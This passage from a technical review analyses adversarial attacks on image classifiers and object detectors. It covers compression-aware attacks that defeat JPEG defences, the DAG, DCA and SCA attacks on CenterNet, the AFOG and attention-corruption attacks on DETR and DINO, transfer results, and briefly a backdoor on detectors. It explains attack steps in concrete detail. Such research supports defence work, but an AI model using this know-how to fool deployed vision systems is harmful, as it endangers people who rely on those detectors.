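To account for JPEG, the attacker includes compression in the optimization and looks for a perturbation that fools the network after the image is compressed. JPEG's rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a slight change in the input usually leaves the output the same, so attackers replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

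Another option is to use real compression when running the network but compute the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. A third option is to train a separate network to imitate the compressor and use that network's gradient.

The same team tested all three attacks on the full ImageNet task in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). Under the best attack, the JPEG-protected ResNet50 scored 5.19%, 0.24% and 0.01% for perturbations of up to 4, 8 and 16 levels. The vision transformer scored below 1% at all three limits. JPEG therefore gives classifiers almost no protection against an attacker who takes it into account.

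Some learned compressors, which are neural networks trained to compress images, do better. Räber, Aczel and colleagues find that those trained to produce realistic-looking results are harder to attack. With the compressor CRDR, ResNet50's accuracy under perturbations of up to 8 levels was 8.60% at the low-realism setting and 21.18% at the high-realism setting. The researchers argue that the compressor fills in plausible new detail, which can cover the perturbation and keeps the image similar to the photographs the classifier was trained on. Even 21.18% is far below the roughly 80% that ResNet50 scores on clean ImageNet images, so realism does not prevent the attack.

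DAG would be easy to adapt in the same way. The attacker would compress the image at every step, recompute the list of correctly labelled proposals on the compressed version, and continue until the detector mislabelled every target after compression. This would remove the weakness in the stopping rule, but would probably require a larger perturbation. Liao and colleagues tested only the original DAG, so their 60% measures how the attack performs without this adaptation.

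Attacks on other kinds of model can also recover when the attacker accounts for JPEG. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an adversarial patch that makes robot-control models fail at their tasks. At a JPEG quality of 50, its success rate was 2%, rising to 28.7% when the attacker included JPEG in the optimisation. This was still substantially lower than without compression, so JPEG gave more lasting protection here than it did for the classifiers.

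### What JPEG costs an object detector

Compression strong enough to remove a perturbation can also make the detector miss objects. *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression on the Performance* (2020) reports that a JPEG quality of 15 cut a detector's mAP on clean images by 22.5%, to 54.5%. At a quality of 5, the loss was 73.4%. The detector found fewer objects and was less confident about those it found, though it still classified them correctly. Retraining on compressed images reduced the loss to 10.8% at a quality of 10. A defender who can retrain the detector can therefore tolerate stronger compression than one who only adds JPEG in front of an existing model.

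*BadDet+* (2026) tests this trade-off on two detectors, FCOS and the transformer-based DINO. In its backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained detector fails whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. JPEG reduced the attack's success only modestly, and mainly at settings that already lowered mAP substantially. This shows that JPEG isn't a general way to clean a detector's input, but it is weak evidence about DAG, because a backdoor trigger isn't a faint perturbation computed for one image.

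The evidence for computed perturbations on object detectors comes mainly from the DAG, DCA and SCA results and Bose and Aarabi's results on a face detector. The attacker didn't account for compression in any of these experiments. The classifier results make it likely that an attacker who did would succeed, but they don't show how much larger the perturbation would have to be.

### When compression makes matters worse

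*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies classifiers that distinguish AI-made images from photographs, rather than object detectors. JPEG compression at a quality of 90 slightly improved their performance under attack. At lower qualities, the damage to the image outweighed the benefit, and the classifiers generally still misjudged the attacked images.

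The order of compression and attack matters too. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who perturbs an image after compression, for example between the file's arrival at a server and the classifier. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 had 79.26% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. A single-step attack reduced this to 23.38%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.86%. Attacking the images after compression instead reduced accuracy to 8.46%.

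One explanation is that compression moves an image closer to the boundary between classes, so a smaller perturbation can change its label. Among points sampled around 100 correctly classified images, the share with the correct label shrank as JPEG quality fell.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the 23.38% and the 8.46% don't appear to come from attacks of the same size. When the paper compares attacks of equal size, accuracy is 10.03% without compression and 8.46% with it. Across four sizes, compressing first lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points more than attacking without compression. This gap narrows as the attack gets stronger, although Evans and colleagues write that it grows. The gap was larger, at 7 to 9 points, on six classifiers trained to resist attacks.

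All these results are for classifiers, but the order of the steps matters just as much for a detector. If a camera compresses its video before the attacker gets access to it, the compression can't remove a perturbation the attacker adds later.

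## Why the attacks had to change for anchor-free and transformer detectors

DAG starts from a list of proposals, and anchor-free detectors don't produce one. Liao and colleagues therefore designed two attacks, DCA and SCA, for Zhou and colleagues' CenterNet that target points on the heatmap it uses to find objects. Transformer-based detectors such as DETR have neither proposals nor a heatmap, so later attacks on them use the detection loss or the network's attention scores.

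### How CenterNet reads objects off a heatmap

CenterNet outputs one heatmap for each class. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, each heatmap has 128 by 128 points, one for every 4 pixels in each direction. Each point has a score between 0 and 1 that estimates whether an object of that class is centred there. At every point, the network also predicts a width, a height and a small correction to the centre.

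The program finds objects by looking for peaks, which are points that score at least as high as their eight neighbours, and reports the peaks that score above a threshold of 0.3. Suppose the "dog" heatmap has a peak of 0.8 at column 50 and row 40, where the predicted size is 120 by 80 pixels. The dog's centre is then near pixel (200, 160), and its box runs from 140 to 260 horizontally and 120 to 200 vertically.

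DAG's loss sums over proposals from a region proposal network (RPN), and R-AP's loss uses the RPN's scores and offsets. CenterNet has no RPN and no second stage to classify the contents of a box, so neither loss can be computed on it. Liao and colleagues conclude that attacks on proposals don't apply to CenterNet. This is true of the published procedures, but DAG's main idea is easy to adapt. DAG also attacks segmentation networks, with pixels as the targets, and a heatmap point has a score for every class much as a pixel does.

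In segmentation, an attack succeeds on a pixel once the pixel has the wrong label, but *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* points out that CenterNet can still find an object after every point that originally detected it has changed class.

### Detected points and their replacements

Liao and colleagues first attacked only the points that CenterNet reported as objects, and the detector often still found the objects. They identified two reasons:

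- A neighbouring background point could take over with the correct class and nearly the same box.
- New peaks could appear elsewhere on the object. In one example, a peak at the centre of a person gave way to two peaks, one on the upper half of the body and one on the lower half, both still labelled "person".

Most of the replacement points had scored only slightly below the detection threshold on the clean image. Liao and colleagues call them "potential pixels" and include them in the attack by targeting every point that scores above 0.1.

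DAG, DCA and SCA all address the problem that a detection the attacker didn't target can replace one the attacker did. DAG covers each object with closely spaced proposals, while DCA and SCA pick the points that are already close to becoming detections. All three use a cut-off of 0.1, and DAG keeps only proposals whose confidence in the true class is above it.

It's unclear how much the extra, near-threshold points contribute. Liao and colleagues write that attacking only the detected points barely reduces mAP. Xie, Hu and colleagues later varied the cut-off and found that raising it weakened the attack, especially above 0.3, where the attack starts to leave out detected points. They credit the near-threshold points with increasing the share of accuracy removed by more than 10 percentage points. If attacking the detected points alone really did almost nothing, the increase should have been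 several times larger.

### DCA and its balanced gradients

DCA, the dense category-wise attack, changes nearly every pixel. At each step it does the following:

1. For each class in the image, it adds up the cross-entropy loss over that class's target points. This loss rises as the probability of the correct class falls.
2. It computes the gradient of each class's loss with respect to the pixels, and divides it by its largest absolute entry.
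3. It adds the rescaled gradients together and keeps only the signs.
4. It moves every colour value by a fixed amount in the direction of its sign.
5. It removes the target points that no longer score above 0.1.

The attack ends when no targets remain or after 30 steps. Xie, Hu and colleagues limited the total change to 5% of the maximum pixel value, about 13 levels, or 0.4 levels per step.

The division in the second step stops one class from dominating. Suppose an image has three brightness values, and the gradient is (8, −4, 2) for "dog" and (−0.2, 0.1, −0.5) for "car". The plain sum is (7.8, −3.9, 1.5), which has the same signs as the dog's gradient, so each value would move in the same direction as it would for the dog alone. Dividing each gradient by its largest absolute value first gives (1, −0.5, 0.25) and (−0.4, 0.2, −1), which sum to (0.6, −0.3, −0.75). The third value now moves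 in the direction that helps to hide the car.

DCA keeps DAG's summed gradients and its shrinking set of targets. But DAG rechecks all its targets at every step, so a target that recovers its true label becomes active again, whereas DCA never restores a point it has removed. Unlike DAG, DCA lowers the probability of the correct class without choosing a wrong label to replace it.

### SCA and its search for a few pixels

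SCA, the sparse category-wise attack, is designed to change as few pixels as possible. Finding the true minimum is computationally intractable, so SCA adapts SparseFool, an approximate method for attacking classifiers. It starts with the class whose remaining target points have the highest total score and finds a dense perturbation that makes the detector misclassify them. Near that perturbed image, it approximates the boundary between the correct and the wrong class as a flat surface. It then goes back to the image it had before that perturbation and changes one colour value at a time, beginning with the most influential, until it reaches the surface. It repeats this process until no target points remain in any class.

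For example, suppose the score must change by 6 to reach the boundary, and three colour values contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 per level. Raising the first value by 12 levels is enough. With a limit of 8 levels per value, the attack would have to change all three. Consistent with this, Liao and colleagues found that a higher limit led to fewer changed pixels and a faster attack.

The SCA paper reports that the attack changes between 0.22% and 0.65% of the pixels on average. At 0.22%, this is fewer than 600 pixels in a 512 by 512 image. But in the 18 example images with a reported figure, SCA changed between 2% and 11.7% of the pixels. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the averages may understate how many pixels the attack usually needs.

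### The claim that DAG attacks one proposal at a time

*Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* attributes both DAG's slowness and its poor transfer to the fact that DAG "only attacks one proposal in each attack iteration". The perturbation supposedly overfits to that proposal, and the attack then needs many more iterations for the other proposals.

DAG's formula contradicts the claim that earlier attacks work on one proposal at a time. At every step, DAG sums the gradients of all the targets that still have their correct label. Its step counts don't fit the claim well either, since it needed only 41 to 47 steps on average for target lists drawn from about 3,000 proposals. In the 2023 version, Xie, Hu and colleagues limit the claim to "some" earlier attacks, but they still present attacking many objects at once as an advance.

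The two attacks combine their targets differently. DAG doesn't balance the classes, so a large dog with hundreds of proposals can outweigh a small car until most of the dog's proposals have changed label. DAG's unsigned steps are also much smaller on average than signed ones, which may be another reason it is slower.

### White-box results and times

DAG, DCA and SCA each reduce the mAP of the detector they were made for to 11% or less on PASCAL VOC. The table gives the average attack time per image and the mAP on COCO. The DAG figures for COCO come from Xie, Hu and colleagues, and the others from Liao and colleagues.

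| Attack | Attacked detector | Time, PASCAL VOC (s) | Time, COCO (s) | COCO mAP, clean → attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 9.8 | 20.4 | 35 → 4 |
| DCA | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 29 → 0.2 |
| DCA | CenterNet, DLA-34 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 37 → 0.2 |
| SCA | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 20.1 | 50.4 | 29 → 2.7 |
| SCA | CenterNet, DLA-34 | 91.5 | 216 | 37 → 3 |

DCA is 14 to 33 times as fast as DAG on PASCAL VOC, while SCA is two to nine times slower than DAG. These ratios compare attacks on different detectors. DAG ran on Faster R-CNN, which has to classify thousands of proposals at every step, and DCA ran on CenterNet, which produces its heatmaps in one pass. DCA's speed advantage therefore comes from both a better update and a detector that takes less computation to attack. Running DAG's update on CenterNet's heatmap points would separate these two effects, but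 neither team did this.

A later version of DCA, DCA-S, changes only the regions that strongly affect the scores of the target points. On PASCAL VOC, it changed 26% to 28% of the pixels and roughly halved the size of the perturbation, but CenterNet still fell to 6% or 7%.

CenterNet can also locate people's joints, using a heatmap for each kind of joint. DCA cut its accuracy on that task from 53% to zero, compared with 11% for an ordinary iterative attack. However, DCA's perturbation was about three times as large.

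### Transfer to CornerNet and back to anchors

Both teams tested whether their attacks transferred to CornerNet, an anchor-free detector that locates objects by their corners instead of their centres. Both report that they applied JPEG compression to the attacked COCO images first.

| Perturbation computed on | Attack | CornerNet mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| – | None | 43 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | DAG | 40 |
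| CenterNet, ResNet-18 | DCA | 38 |
| CenterNet, ResNet-18 | SCA | 35 |
| CenterNet, DLA-34 | DCA | 13 |
| CenterNet, DLA-34 | SCA | 12 |

Replacing DAG on Faster R-CNN with DCA on the smaller CenterNet gains only 2 points, while changing CenterNet's backbone gains another 25. The source network therefore matters much more here than the choice between these attacks, and the results don't show that perturbations transfer because they attack a whole category at once. Liao and colleagues suggest that the more accurate DLA-34 network helps because its heatmaps are more concentrated on the objects, but they illustrate this with a single image.

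Perturbations also transfer from anchor-free to anchor-based detectors. On PASCAL VOC, perturbations computed on the DLA-34 CenterNet cut Faster R-CNN's accuracy from 71% to 53% with DCA and to 44% with SCA. SSD300's accuracy fell from 77% to 67% with DCA and to 62% with SCA. In the other direction, the feature attack OSFD reduced the accuracy of the anchor-free FCOS to almost zero with perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN. An attack aimed at proposals can't run on an anchor-free detector, but lacking anchors does little to prevent perturbations from transferring.

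### How DETR predicts a set of objects

DETR, the Detection Transformer, drops non-maximum suppression (NMS) as well as anchors. A backbone such as ResNet-50 turns the image into a grid of features. An encoder then updates each grid position with information from the others, weighted by attention. A decoder applies a fixed set of learned queries, 100 in the original model, to the encoder's output. Each query returns either one box with a class or "no object".

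Training matches each real object to exactly one query and teaches the remaining queries to predict "no object". A second box on the same object counts as an error, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and does not need NMS.

*Corrupting Attention* argues that attacks built for proposals, anchors or objectness scores are much less effective against DETR because it has no such outputs. DETR still outputs class scores and boxes for its queries, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for them. DETR also makes far fewer predictions for an attacker to spoil than the thousands in Faster R-CNN or SSD.

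### Older attacks on transformers

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues introduced the AFOG attack and compared many attacks on transformers in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025). The table below combines some of their figures with the result from *Corrupting Attention*, using COCO mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. GHFD is a newer attack on a detector's intermediate features.

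| Attack | Computed on | Limit (levels) | DETR, ResNet-50 (%) | DINO, Swin-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| DAG | Another model | 16 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| UEA | Another model | 16 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| R-AP | Another model | 16 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| GHFD | Another model | 16 | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| AFOG | The victim | 8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Attention corruption | The victim | 8 | 0.97 | 1.44 |

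The older attacks leave DETR with 59% to 68% of its accuracy and the Swin-L detector with nearly 90%. These results reflect poor transfer and are little evidence of how robust the transformers are, because the DAG perturbations were made for a different network. When the attacker computes the perturbation on DETR itself, with half the pixel limit, DETR loses almost all of its accuracy.

The figures for the older attacks are also less certain than they look. Yahn and colleagues copied them from the paper that introduced GHFD, and *Corrupting Attention* copied them from Yahn and colleagues, so both tables report the same measurement. Yahn and colleagues label the last column only "Swin", while *Corrupting Attention* labels it "DINO", so the clean score of 56.8% may not be for the model originally tested. The table also lists 50 iterations for UEA, whose trained generator needs only one pass.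 The GHFD team may therefore have adapted the attacks, and its version of DAG may differ from the original, which sets no limit on how much each pixel can change.

Yahn and colleagues are inconsistent about whether two other attacks in their comparison are transferred or direct. Their table lists GARSDC, which reduced DETR to 6.0% and can need more than 3,000 iterations, as computed on another model, but their text groups it with attacks on the victim. They list EBAD, which left DETR at 34.9%, as an attack on the victim, but describe that result as a transfer from one DETR model to another.

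### AFOG and the detection loss

AFOG needs no component unique to transformers. It takes the detector's output on the clean image as correct, then changes the pixels to make the boxes and classes differ from it, much as TOG's untargeted attack raises the training loss. AFOG adds a map of weights, one per pixel, that multiplies the perturbation, and it updates the map and the perturbation together over 10 steps. If the perturbation is 2 levels at two pixels and the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the actual changes are 3 levels and 1. The weights let the attack concentrate on sensitive areas even though the perturbation takes signed steps of equal size.

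The map helps only moderately. Removing it changed the attacked mAP by 15% on average, with the largest change, 30.6%, on the InternImage detector. InternImage scored 7.3% under the full attack, so it would have scored only around 10% without the map, compared with 56.9% on clean images. An ordinary iterative attack on the detection loss is therefore enough to break these transformers.

Yahn and colleagues tested twelve transformer-based detectors with clean scores from 42.1% to 62.9%. The untargeted attack reduced these scores to between 3.8% and 25.6%. A vanishing version, which uses an empty list of objects as TOG's does, reduced every score to 5.1% or less. The largest model, EVA, has over a billion parameters, but its score still fell from 62.1% to 4.1%. Attacking it took about 54 seconds per image, compared with about one second for the smallest DETR.

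However, AFOG's perturbations can lose most of their effect when the attacked images are resized. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR with a limit of 30 levels and measured 13.23% mAP on PASCAL VOC images at the size the attack used. After they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, DETR scored 66.56%, compared with 80.3% on clean images.

### Corrupting the attention scores

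*Corrupting Attention* uses the detected boxes to select grid positions, but otherwise doesn't use the detector's output to compute the perturbation. It changes the image so that the encoder's raw attention scores at those positions move towards a deliberately bad pattern, which it computes once from the clean image. It takes 10 signed steps and limits the perturbation to 8 levels.

Suppose a position on a dog has raw attention scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three other positions. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so nearly all the information comes from the first position. The "dispersion" pattern sets all the raw scores to zero, which gives each position a weight of one third. "Re-ranking" reverses the order to 0, 3 and 4, which reduces the first position's weight to about 0.01. Of the two other patterns, one shuffles the scores at random and the other moves the highest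 score to the least relevant position.

| Pattern | DETR, ResNet-50 (%) | DINO, Swin-L (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise, same limit | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| All scores equal (dispersion) | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Order reversed (re-ranking) | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Moved peak | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Random shuffle | 2.58 | 9.22 |

DINO uses deformable attention, in which each position attends to only a few sampled locations, so the attack works on two quite different attention mechanisms. As in DAG, raw scores are a better target than probabilities. Applying the dispersion pattern to the softmax outputs left DETR with 7.96%, compared with 0.97% when it was applied to the raw scores.

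*Corrupting Attention* concludes that the weakness lies in the attention structure. The experiments don't quite establish this, because the perturbation has to pass through the backbone first and may ruin its features. Giving the detector a clean image and replacing its attention scores directly would show whether bad attention alone is enough to make it fail.

*Corrupting Attention* also omits AFOG's vanishing version from its comparison. On the Swin-L detector, the paper compares its 1.44% with AFOG's 7.3%, but the vanishing version had already reached 2.4%. On EVA, the vanishing version left 4.1%, while dispersion left 11.56%. The attention attack is clearly the strongest on DETR, but on the DINO models an attack on the output can do about as well or better.

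### What limits transfer to transformers

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional to transformer-based detectors, but their results are more mixed. The table shows the share of mAP that three attacks removed from detectors not used to compute the perturbation. CAA computed its perturbations from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, and the other two attacks used Faster R-CNN.

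| Attacked detector | Backbone | CAA, stronger setting (%) | EBAD (%) | OSFD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 96.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 47.4 | 93.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8 | 16.7 | 77.6 |
| YOLOX-l | CSPNet | 10.6 | 10.9 | 70.2 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

DETR loses more accuracy than the convolutional detector FCOS under two of the three attacks, and far more than YOLOX, also convolutional, under all three. Only DINO resists every attack. DETR has the same ResNet-50 backbone as the Faster R-CNN whose gradients were used to generate the attacks, while DINO has a large transformer backbone. The backbone therefore explains these results better than transformer-based box prediction does. Winter and colleagues note that DINO and YOLOX may look robust partly because the benchmark generated no attacks from them.

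Perturbations transfer much more easily to a DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone. Attention-corruption perturbations computed on DETR with the same backbone cut this DINO's score from 49.2% to 12.19%, and those computed on this DINO cut DETR's score from 42.1% to 12.35%. AFOG's perturbations transferred nearly as well from DINO to DETR, cutting DETR's score to 13.20%, and somewhat less well from DETR to DINO, cutting DINO's score to 17.81%.

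Printed patches can also transfer better from a convolutional detector to a transformer than to another convolutional detector. *AdvSerial* reports that patches computed on YOLO detectors succeeded 16% to 62% of the time on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, but 4% to 30% of the time on the convolutional Faster R-CNN. Patches computed on D-DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO detectors.
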